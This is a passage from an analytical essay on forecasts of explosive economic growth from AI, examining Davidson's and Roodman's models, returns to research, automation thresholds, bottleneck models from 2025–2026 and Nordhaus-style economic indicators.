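Bloom and colleagues got their −2.1 using yet another measure of research effort. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which approximates the number of researchers. Roodman repeated their calculation with consumer prices in place of wages and got −3.0. Wages have risen faster than prices, so research effort grew more by his measure, and each unit of it appears to have achieved less.

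For each estimate, the table shows the total feedback from a 1% rise in output. The last column adds 0.5% for population, in line with Davidson's assumption that capital and labour together have an exponent of 0.9.

| Data used to estimate *φ* | *φ*, counting spending | Feedback if births don't respond to output | Feedback if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 0.2 | 1.65% | 2.15% |
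| Dividing line without population | −0.67 | 1.00% | 1.50% |
| World output since 1000 CE | −1.3 | 0.83% | 1.33% |
| US research, 1930–2015 | −3.0 | 0.65% | 1.15% |

For any *φ* between −9 and −0.67, growth accelerates if births respond to output and stabilizes if they don't. The demographic explanation works within that range, which includes the two lower estimates of *φ*. It fails at *φ* = 0.2, where capital and research alone keep growth accelerating.

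That is a serious problem for combining the long-run curve with the demographic explanation. By Roodman's approximation, a *φ* of −0.67 corresponds to a scale effect of about 0.36, and his four samples gave values from 0.43 to 0.63. Taken at face value, all the fits that produced the explosion forecast imply that falling births should not have prevented the explosion.

The value of *φ* that separates steady from explosive growth also depends on what research requires. In Kremer's and Jones's models, the input to research is people, so a richer society with the same number of researchers makes discoveries no faster. Growth then stays steady as long as *φ* is below 1, and Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1 is well below that. If money can replace researchers, for example by buying better laboratories, higher output also speeds up research, and *φ* must be under a threshold below 1 for growth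 to stay steady.

Education offsets some of the effect of falling births on growth. Parents who have fewer children often spend more on each, so some of the output that used to support extra people now pays for extra skills. Roodman included this in his example with four inputs, where advancing technology shifts investment from births to education, and growth still tended to explode. In that example, the response of births to output keeps weakening but never reaches zero.

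Removing population from the example altogether leaves capital and education with exponents of 0.3 each and lowers the dividing line from −0.67 to −1.5. Growth would then accelerate at −1.3, the value estimated from data since 1000 CE, but not at −3, the American value. Davidson doubted that education could keep growing in this way, since people have finite minds and lifespans. This is a good reason to expect the effect to fade eventually, but it doesn't show that education was too weak to replace population in the twentieth century.

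### Why Davidson preferred the later estimates

Davidson rejected the long-run estimate of 0.2 for *φ* for two reasons. First, a value that high should have kept frontier growth accelerating through the last 120 years, but it did not accelerate. Second, the estimate may include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and for starting businesses. These would have made research look more productive over the long run than it was at any one time.

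The first reason is partly circular. The question is whether falling births can explain why the acceleration ended, and Davidson uses the fact that it ended to rule out the values at which falling births couldn't explain it. This reasoning is sound for someone who already accepts the demographic explanation, but not for someone who suspects a different cause or thinks the acceleration has only paused.

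The estimate of −1.3 has a similar weakness. Starting the series in 1000 CE gives more weight to recent slow growth, which lowers the estimated scale effect and therefore *φ*. Roodman's formula for converting a scale effect to *φ* also assumes that every input, including population, responds to output throughout the period. If births stopped responding, the formula wrongly attributes the resulting slowdown to research. So if the demographic explanation is right, −1.3 is probably too low, and the true value could be on the other side of the dividing line.

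The American estimate is much better evidence because it compares research spending directly with productivity and makes no assumption about births. It does depend on the lack of acceleration, since it is low because productivity growth did not rise as research expanded, but measuring what research achieved is a legitimate way to find *φ*. Its main weakness is that it covers only one country for 85 years, while ideas spread across borders.

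### Whether ideas became harder to find

A rival explanation is that the acceleration may have ended because research itself became less productive, which would mean that *φ* fell. Jones used a *φ* of 0.5, with research input measured by the number of researchers, to reproduce the long history of population and income. He tried several values and kept the one that seemed to fit best. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the twentieth century is −2.1.

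In the models Davidson examined, growth accelerates at either value if births respond to output, but not otherwise. He concluded that the crucial factor was the demographic transition rather than the falling returns to research, although he thought it reasonable to remain uncertain.

His conclusion is less secure than it sounds. In Kremer's simple model, the scale effect equals 1 − (1 − *φ*) × land's share of output. With a *φ* of −2.1 and a land share of one third, the top of Kremer's range, the scale effect is slightly below zero, so growth would not accelerate even if births kept responding. With a land share of one tenth, which is more plausible for a modern economy, the scale effect is 0.69. But the model then requires population to rise immediately by about 10% for every 1% improvement in technology, which no real population could keep up.

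His test also asks only whether growth accelerates, not how quickly. With a *φ* of −3, counting spending, Roodman's approximation gives a scale effect of about 0.15 even when every input responds to output. Solving the same equations exactly, without depreciation, gives 0.2. Either is far below the 0.55 of the long-run fit, and the difference is large in practice:

| Scale effect | Rise in the growth rate while output grew 5.4-fold, as it did from 1970 to 2020 | Years for growth to go from 3% to 30% |
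|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 150% | 55 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 150 |
| 0.15 | 29% | 200 |

If the American estimate applies to the world, growth would have sped up only slightly since 1970 even if people had gone on having more children as they grew richer. Lower returns to research would then explain most of the gap between actual growth and the long-run curve, and falling births would explain the rest by preventing that slight acceleration. If *φ* is still near 0.2, falling births would not have ended the acceleration. Neither case supports attributing most of the shortfall to falling births.

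Spending on research is another reason to lower the forecast. Frontier countries have devoted a growing share of output to research, which should have raised their growth above what a model with a constant share predicts. Davidson himself said that this made the lack of acceleration more surprising. The simplest explanation is that each unit of research now achieves less.

However, *φ* may change. Davidson suggested that technological progress might alternate between difficult stretches and easier ones in which one discovery leads to many others. In another easier stretch, growth could accelerate again without any change in births. If returns stay low, replacing people with machines would restore the loop, but the resulting acceleration might be much weaker than in the past.

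### What was measured and what was chosen

Demographers measured the fall in births, and economists measured how much American research spending grew and how little productivity growth responded. But the effect of falling births on GWP has to be estimated with a model, because no data show how the twentieth century would have gone if people had kept having more children as they grew richer.

Davidson had to choose the models, the exponent on capital, the period from which to take *φ*, and whether education could stand in for extra people. These choices matter because the estimates of *φ* fall on both sides of the dividing line. He gave semi-endogenous models a weight of about 75% based on his judgement of which theory best explains steady modern growth, not on a calculation from the data.

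He had good reason to lower the forecast, because the long-run curve assumes that higher output leads to more births, which is no longer true. The evidence is much weaker for his view that this change did more than the falling yield of research to end the acceleration in growth.

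## AI as a substitute for labour as a reason to raise the forecast

Davidson lowered the forecast because extra output no longer leads to a larger population, but raised it again because AI might one day do the work of people. A society could then invest in AI workers as it already invests in factories, and its labour force would grow with its output.

Davidson illustrated the idea with an extreme case in which Google announces AI robots that can perform any human task at a lower cost. Total labour then equals human labour plus robot labour. Like other capital, the stock of robots grows when people invest output in it and shrinks as robots wear out. Labour can again be accumulated, so the old loop can restart with robots in place of people. More ideas raise output, some of that output is invested in more robots, and those robots produce more ideas.

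### What the argument takes from history

Davidson argues partly from history. Growth accelerated while labour was accumulable and stopped accelerating afterwards, so by default he expected it to accelerate again if AI makes labour accumulable again. All the doubts about the long-run record apply to this argument. If growth was roughly flat until 1800 and then jumped, or if coal and new crops mattered more than the number of people having ideas, there is less reason to expect a growing robot workforce to repeat the pattern.

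The rest of Davidson's case uses no ancient data, so someone who thinks the population figures for 10,000 BCE are worthless can still accept it. It starts from economists' models of the steady growth since about 1900, in which extra capital adds less and less to output because there are only so many workers to use it. Handing out laptops, for example, raises output only until everyone has as many as they can use. AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit. When Davidson added such AI to the standard models and changed nothing else, most of them produced explosive growth.

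The explosion date of 2047 comes from the long-run curve alone. In the modern models, growth speeds up once AI becomes good enough, but a forecaster has to get that date from another source. The AI argument therefore raises the probability of explosive growth, but it doesn't fix the long-run curve's problems as a basis for forecasting.

### The threshold for accelerating growth

Davidson calculated how much of the work capital would have to do. In his model, adapted from one by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, capital and labour both produce goods and do research. A 1% increase in capital raises output by *α*% and research by *β*%. The returns to research, *φ*, determine how much harder each new improvement is to find.

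The condition for accelerating growth comes from following a 1% improvement in technology through the model:

1. Output rises by 1%, and investment rises with it, which eventually adds 1% to capital.
2. The extra capital raises output by a further *α*%, which pays for still more capital. All the rounds together add 1 / (1 − *α*)% to capital.
3. This capital raises research by *β* / (1 − *α*)%.
4. Because ideas have become harder to find, research has to rise by (1 − *φ*)% just to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

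Growth therefore accelerates if *β* / (1 − *α*) is greater than 1 − *φ*.

Davidson set *φ* at −2, close to the estimate from American research, so the right side is 3. Capital receives about 40% of income, which suggests exponents of 0.4 and gives 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, on the left. The extra capital supplies less than a quarter of the research needed, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI did people's work, capital would gain labour's exponent in addition to its own. With exponents of 0.9, which leave 0.1 for land and other natural resources, the left side is 9, above the 3 needed for growth to accelerate.

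| Capital exponent (both *α* and *β*) | *β* / (1 − *α*) | *φ* above which growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 |

(Davidson's text has "α + β = 0.9" here, but his result of 9 requires each exponent to be 0.9. If they only added up to 0.9, at 0.45 each, the left side would be 0.82 and growth would not accelerate.)

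At a *φ* of −2, growth accelerates once the exponents sum to more than 0.75. If capital and labour together account for 0.9, AI has to replace 70% of labour's contribution to reach that threshold. Davidson thought this could happen by the end of the century but probably not within a couple of decades. He noted that capital's share of income had risen by 5% in 20 years. Even if he meant percentage points, the rise from 40% to 75% would take 140 years at that pace, so capital's share would have to grow much faster to reach the threshold by 2100.

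The result also depends on natural resources being unimportant. If their exponent were 0.25 instead of 0.1, complete automation would only just bring the economy to the threshold.

Growth can still accelerate slowly after the threshold is passed. With exponents of 0.9 and a *φ* of −2, solving the model's equations without depreciation gives a scale effect of only about 0.13. On a smooth curve with that scale effect, growth takes about 230 years to rise from 3% to 30%, compared with 55 years at Roodman's 0.55. So if ideas stay as hard to find as they have been in the United States, restoring the old feedback loop would not be enough for explosive growth by 2100. Automation itself would also have to give the economy a sudden boost, which is possible if AI workers are cheap enough to multiply quickly.

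### How easily capital can replace labour

The threshold calculation holds the exponents fixed, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of exactly 1. (This *σ* is unrelated to the *σ* in Roodman's equation, which set the size of random shocks.) The table shows what happens at other values of *σ* when capital and labour start out equally important, labour stays at 1 and capital grows.

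| Capital | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 1 | Output if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With *σ* at 0.5, output can never exceed 2 however many machines there are, because the machines need people to work with. With *σ* above 1, output has no limit and eventually rises almost in proportion to capital. Having *σ* above 1 is a weaker condition than perfect substitution, and means that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, could make up for the loss of any worker.

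AI might raise *σ* above 1 in research before it does so in the production of goods, or the other way round. Davidson derived a condition for each combination:

| *σ* in production | *σ* in research | Growth accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | *φ* is above 1 |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Doubling capital and labour doubles output |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | *φ* is above 0 |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | *β* / (1 − *α*) exceeds 1 − *φ*, with both exponents near 1 |

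Automating research alone is therefore not enough if *φ* is −2. In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek likewise concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, but automating research might not.

Davidson had four replies. First, growth would rise for a while as AI took over research, even if the increase didn't last. Second, some estimates already put *φ* above 0, and it could rise in future. Third, research is much more productive in some fields than in the economy as a whole. Estimates of *φ* are about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, so AI workers could become cheaper and more numerous at an accelerating rate even if research elsewhere progressed slowly. Fourth, automated researchers might work out how to automate production. Davidson found this reply the most convincing. It is plausible, but it depends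 on a guess about what automated researchers would achieve, and none of the equations contain that guess.

### What happens if one task still needs people

Labour consists of many tasks, and AI may master some long before others. In the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, every task is essential, and *σ*, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is below 1. A machine may be a perfect substitute for a person within a task, but a surplus of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. In Davidson's example, machines make the bread and cheese for a sandwich but a person still has to put them together, so the number of sandwiches depends on that person.

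Suppose an economy has two tasks that receive equal spending at first, with an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 0.5 between them. Machines take over one task and increase its output by 30% a year. People do the other and get better at it by 1% a year.

| Year | Automated task | Human task | Total output | Share of spending on automated task | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 15.5% |
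| 5 | 3.7 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 22% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 7% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.22 | 2.4 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Total growth is the spending-weighted average of growth in the two tasks. As the automated task becomes abundant, its price falls so far that people spend less on it, and its growth eventually adds almost nothing to total growth, as happened with agriculture. Davidson used this mechanism to explain why a century of automation had not raised growth.

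However, the limit may take a long time to bind. If the human task receives only 5% of spending at the start, growth begins at 28.5% and stays above 15% for nearly 12 years, by which time output has risen elevenfold. Davidson similarly argued that even if machines can never replace human carers, growth could be explosive until most spending went on care.

Lasting fast growth requires continued automation. In the task model, growth stays higher if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and it accelerates if that fraction rises, for example from a half to two thirds and then three quarters. Machines also have to keep improving. Davidson thought this model was the best guide to how capable AI would have to be, though he listed several faults. In the model, displaced workers move to other tasks at once, which is too optimistic. On the other hand, the model doesn't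 allow firms to redesign their work to avoid a bottleneck, and inventing a new task can only reduce output.

### Whether growth could reach 30%

If machines can do everything, output is proportional to capital, and growth equals *s* × *A* − *δ*, where *s* is the share of output invested, *A* is the yearly output per dollar of capital, and *δ* is the depreciation rate. A fairly typical modern economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital's value a year, and has about 40 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital. These figures give growth of 3%. Growth of 30% would require $1.75 of output per dollar of capital. Explosive growth therefore depends on AI workers being cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to do the work.

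Hanson made an early calculation of this kind in 2001. He assumed that computers become twice as productive every two years and eventually do all the work that people do. Growth in his model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year. They left out technological progress, so all the growth in their model comes from building more machines and AI workers. Output grows that fast if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people save. If people save 20%, this is about $15,000.

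Their estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000. They divided 3 × 10^22, a best guess of the number of operations a human brain performs in a year, by the 2 × 10^18 operations a dollar of hardware could perform in a year. At ten times that cost, the same model gives growth of only about 6%, before depreciation. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and covers computing and electricity but not the robot bodies that physical work would require. But the model also holds the price of computing constant, and that price has tended to fall.

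Erdil and Besiroglu gave two other arguments for explosive growth. The first is that if ideas are as hard to find as in the American data, growth accelerates when the combined exponent on machines and AI workers exceeds 0.68. This threshold is slightly below Davidson's 0.75 because output pays for the research directly, and better technology also raises output. The second is that if automation happened within a few years, the one-off increase in output might briefly push growth above 30%, even without lasting acceleration.

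They also assessed nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and a preference for human-made goods. They judged none of these decisive and complained that many critics cite bottlenecks without calculating how much growth those bottlenecks would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

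### Growth models from 2025 and 2026

In older models, economists usually chose how much work AI does and then calculated growth. In more recent models, they also try to explain how AI improves. *GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, combines a forecast of AI development based on computing power with a model of automation and a semi-endogenous growth model. The growth model includes adjustment costs, which slow growth by making rapid investment expensive. Epoch AI published GATE as an interactive tool in which users choose the parameters, so the growth rates depend on their beliefs about AI.

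*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slow acceleration. It calls essential tasks "weak links" and sets the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of *σ* between capital and labour range from 0.3 to 0.7, and these are upper limits for the *σ* between tasks because they include firms' ability to move tasks from people to machines. A *σ* below 1 would also explain why the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power increased enormously.

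They then asked what would happen if AI performed some tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share *x* of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − *x*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)). For software, at 2% of GDP, the gain is below 1%. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, it is about 19% (they print 18%). The result is very sensitive to *σ*, though:

| Share of GDP performed infinitely well | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.75 |
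|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.19 times as large | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In their full model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and automation speeds up research. They set *φ* to −2 and tried two speeds of automation. If machines continue to improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster case is a dramatic forecast, since growth has to pass 30% between 2040 and 2060, and income becomes infinite only about a decade later than in Roodman's forecast.

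The faster version also starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate. Roodman's model had a similar problem, and correcting it would probably delay the explosion here too.

The historical half of the work is less reliable than its precise figures imply. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated since 1950, which they admit was a "heroic measurement". They mainly estimate that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but the figure dropped to 0.1 when they halved ChatGPT's automation rate. Their paper is also a draft, and its numbers are still changing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives 13% for their fastest case in 2040, compared with 9.6% in the March draft. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner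 than Jones and Tonetti assume.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth. Jones shares this view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that the large gains will take longer to arrive because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

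A model of automated research gives a much faster result. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that improve one another, so that better software, for instance, could speed up the design of better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

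The estimates of six years and several decades differ partly because the two models start at different points. Davidson and colleagues start when AI already does all software research. Jones and Tonetti start with today's economy, so their estimate includes the time it takes for machines to take over. The two teams also disagree about how quickly the remaining bottlenecks would ease. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti's calculations suggest that it may not advance that fast.

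*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining AI progress, which can keep accelerating without any outside increase in people or computing power, from the more extreme case of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. A shortage of people, computing power or data can stop either, unless higher output pays for enough new computers and data to overcome it.

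### Physical, regulatory and social limits

All these models leave out obstacles that could keep growth below 30% even if AI could do every job. Mining and transporting materials takes time, as do the physical experiments that much research depends on. Davidson replied that complex systems can grow very fast, citing some bacteria that double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, but this example shows little about an economy that has to build mines and power stations. His better evidence was that China grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, although it did so partly by adopting technology that other countries had already developed.

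Technology must also reach a physical ceiling eventually. Growth would then stop accelerating, but it could continue as investment kept multiplying machines until resources ran short. No one knows how far away the ceiling is. Davidson found it somewhat reassuring that no essential task has yet reached a limit that halted productivity growth in the whole economy.

Governments might restrict AI, but Davidson argued that the rewards for allowing it would be huge and that a single permissive country would be enough for explosive growth. World growth could then exceed 30% only if that country grew faster than that. If it produced a fifth of world output and grew by 40% a year while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% after about eight years. The country would have to keep up that pace without running out of imported materials. Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation seriously but thought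 stopping explosive growth would probably require lasting cooperation between governments, which becomes harder to enforce as training AI gets cheaper.

People may also insist on human carers, athletes or priests. Davidson replied that any group without this preference could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output. He also doubted that countries would let their spending on automated tasks shrink to nothing, because those tasks include making weapons and controlling resources. That seems right for competing countries, though military spending would not necessarily raise living standards.

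People's slowness to adjust to new technology could also cause delays. Davidson noted that people already manage companies that grow by 30% a year, but such companies hire workers and buy supplies from a much larger economy that grows slowly, which the world as a whole can't do. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

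### What the models derive and what they assume

| Model | Assumption about AI | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's 2001 model | Computers do all work and double in productivity every two years | 45% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | An AI worker costs $15,000, and people save 20% of output | 30% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve at their past rate | 2.5% a year per person by 2075 |
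| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve like computers | 9.6% a year per person by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinite within six years |

The right-hand column follows mathematically from the middle one, given each model's other parameters. Economists mostly agree on this part. Jones and Tonetti, who expect the slowest acceleration, also find that growth explodes once machines can do every task. The models can't show whether AI will be able to do the work, how much it will cost, or how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

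Economists have data for some of the parameters, including *φ*, the capital exponents and *σ*, but all of it comes from economies in which people did the research and ran the machines. AI might change *φ* and the capital exponents, and it would have to change them for the forecast to rise. But the *σ* between tasks depends on how willing people are to accept more of one thing in place of another, and there is no obvious reason for AI to change that. Past data are therefore a better guide to the bottlenecks than to the speed of automation.

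## What economic data show so far about AI replacing labour

Growth models can't show whether AI will come to do most of people's work, but economic data might, if broad replacement affects other measures before it affects world output. However, tractors, assembly lines and computers also replaced labour, and output per person in the most advanced economies kept growing at about 2% a year. A measurement is therefore a reason to raise the growth forecast only if it is more likely when AI is about to replace labour broadly than when AI resembles earlier automation.

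A forecaster updates by multiplying her odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods. Suppose she gives broad replacement within 20 years a one in three chance, which is odds of 1 to 2. Evidence that is twice as likely in a world with replacement as in one without it raises her probability to 50%, and evidence that is half as likely lowers it to 20%. If the ratio is 1, she should stay at one in three, however striking the evidence is. Broad replacement has never happened, so nobody can estimate these ratios from past cases, and any figure is a judgement about how the two worlds would differ.

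### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what the American economy should look like as it approached runaway growth. He described one test of consumer demand and six of production, using data to about 2014. By Davidson's count, five of the seven tests in the version published in 2021 pointed away from an approaching acceleration, and two pointed towards one around 2100.

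One of those two involves capital's share of income. As machines take over work, money that firms used to pay in wages goes to the machines' owners, so capital's share should rise towards 100%. Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80%. In the United States, the share had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

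The date depends heavily on *σ*. In the simulated economy, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (*σ* − 1) / *σ*. That ratio has to rise sixfold for capital's share to go from 40% to 80%. At a *σ* of 1.25 the power is 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6^5, or nearly 7,800, which takes 73 years at 13% a year. At a *σ* of 2 it has to grow only 36-fold, which takes 29 years at the same rate. If AI raises *σ*, extending the trend since 2000 in a straight line will give a date that is much too late.

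The rise in capital's share of income is weak evidence about AI, because it began two decades before firms had language models to use. Nordhaus also warned that some economists attribute much of it to housing or mismeasurement. The rise is about as likely whether or not AI will cause explosive growth, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1. A much faster rise would be stronger evidence. The threshold for accelerating growth is a capital share of about 75%. To get there from 40% in 20 years, the share would have to rise by 1.75 points a year, nearly four times as fast as Nordhaus found.

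The other favourable test used the share of computers, software and similar assets in the total capital stock. That share was rising too, but so slowly that Nordhaus estimated the acceleration was more than a century away. Within that category, the share of computers and other information equipment had recently fallen.

Productivity gave the clearest negative result. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for, peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, Nordhaus found. He also checked whether statisticians were missing gains from digital technology. If they were, productivity should have appeared to surge in the industries that use computers, and it had not. But in his own simulation, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years, so forecasters should expect a long period of ordinary productivity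 growth whether or not explosive growth is coming. A likelihood ratio of about 0.8 therefore seems fair for AI replacing labour within 20 years, and it should be well below that for replacement within five.

Two of the tests can't support any ratio. Nordhaus expected capital per dollar of output to rise ever faster, but found that it had been falling slowly since 1960. It is not clear that it should rise. Growth of 30% a year would require capital per dollar of output to fall, from $2.50 to 57 cents in a typical modern economy. However, Nordhaus adjusted capital for quality, which could push his measure up.

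The elasticity of substitution is no better as a test. Nordhaus found estimates close to 1 and concluded that "the data speak softly if at all". *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) weakens the case for inferring later growth from today's elasticity. In its model, firms accumulate data that never wear out and that steadily improve machines within each task. These improvements eventually outweigh the bottlenecks between tasks, and output reaches infinity in finite time even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at the start. A low elasticity now is therefore compatible with explosive growth later, as well as with its absence.

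The remaining test looked at demand, using 89 categories of American consumption from 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Nordhaus noted that even if those categories had gained share, this would not have led to unlimited growth.

Counting results for and against gives a false sense of precision, since several tests measure the same thing in different ways. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* sorted the tests into just two classes of evidence, both against an early acceleration. Davidson similarly lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 in response to the tests, but he barely changed it for 2050–2100 because he didn't know how much warning such data would give.

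### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a running update of Nordhaus's exercise. The 1 July 2026 version keeps three of his indicators and adds nine. The researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator normally fluctuates, then simulate what it would have done since if it had stayed around its 2010 level. An actual value in the top fifth of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, one in the top twentieth as strong evidence, and one in the bottom fifth as evidence against one.

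Six of the 12 indicators came out neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. None was contradictory. The other six were:

| US indicator | Rating | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
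| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not clearly outside their past range |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |

If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, the chance of six or more landing in the top fifth would be about 2%. But they are not independent, and the comparison with 2010 means that an old trend scores highly just by continuing. The researchers chose this comparison deliberately because they regard a trend's persistence as evidence. It can help assess whether the economy is moving towards a transformation, but it doesn't show whether AI has changed the economy's course. Both strong ratings went to trends that were well under way before 2019. Their ratio is again about 1. The same goes for information equipment, which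 reached its present share once before, around the dot-com boom, without broad replacement of labour following.

Interest rates are harder to interpret. The Stanford researchers expect them to rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer need a higher return to persuade them to save. In Nordhaus's draft, they fall to zero as growth accelerates. No ratio is defensible when economists disagree about the direction.

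The most direct of the new indicators measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work at any stage. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. This is weak evidence against AI replacing labour in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because AI could take over office work long before it takes over mines and factories.

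Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that firms were entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He explains this with a J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology, which depresses measured productivity, and collect the gains later. Five months after he made this argument, the lab's tracker showed labour productivity growing no faster than it had recently. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since one good year can fall within normal fluctuation.

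Even if Brynjolfsson is right, the surge is only weak evidence for or against explosive growth from AI. US productivity growth also roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then fell back. Another successful round of ordinary automation would produce a surge of about this size.

Usage data suggest that generative AI is widely used, but only for a small share of work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 4.1% of American work hours involved generative AI in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. Even if AI had doubled output in all those hours, total output would have had a one-time rise of 5.7%. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in France, run from late February to early April 2026,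 two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Firms expected larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years.

### Fast growth in a small sector

In 2021 Davidson took seriously the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively. Manufacturing had grown much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution was visible in GDP, so an explosion driven by AI should appear first in some sector that could come to dominate output. He thought the lack of such a sector was evidence against explosive growth within about two decades, but wondered whether machine learning might be the early sign, since one forecast had its market growing by 42% a year.

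The objection no longer holds as he stated it. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, has multiplied its revenue since 2022. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022. That is growth of about 35% a year, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double the 2025 figure.

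If a sector with 1% of output doubled every year at constant prices while everything else grew by 3%, total growth would pass 30% in about six years. But computing gets cheaper as it gets more plentiful. If its price halves each time its quantity doubles, spending on it stays at 1% of the total, and it adds only about one percentage point to growth each year. Total growth accelerates only if buyers devote a growing share of their spending to the sector, so Nvidia's revenue is better evidence of acceleration than the computing power of its chips. Yet that revenue comes mostly from other companies' investment, so it reflects what they expect AI to earn rather than what it has earned. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies spending heavily on AI risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

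*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the price of using AI capital together with the share of income that goes to its owners. A falling price shows only that the companies making AI are getting better at it. The effect on the owners' share depends on how the rest of the economy responds, which again depends on *σ*, here the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. If AI became ten times cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of AI owners' income to workers' income would fall to about a third of its previous level at a *σ* of 0.5, but would roughly triple at a *σ* of 1.5.

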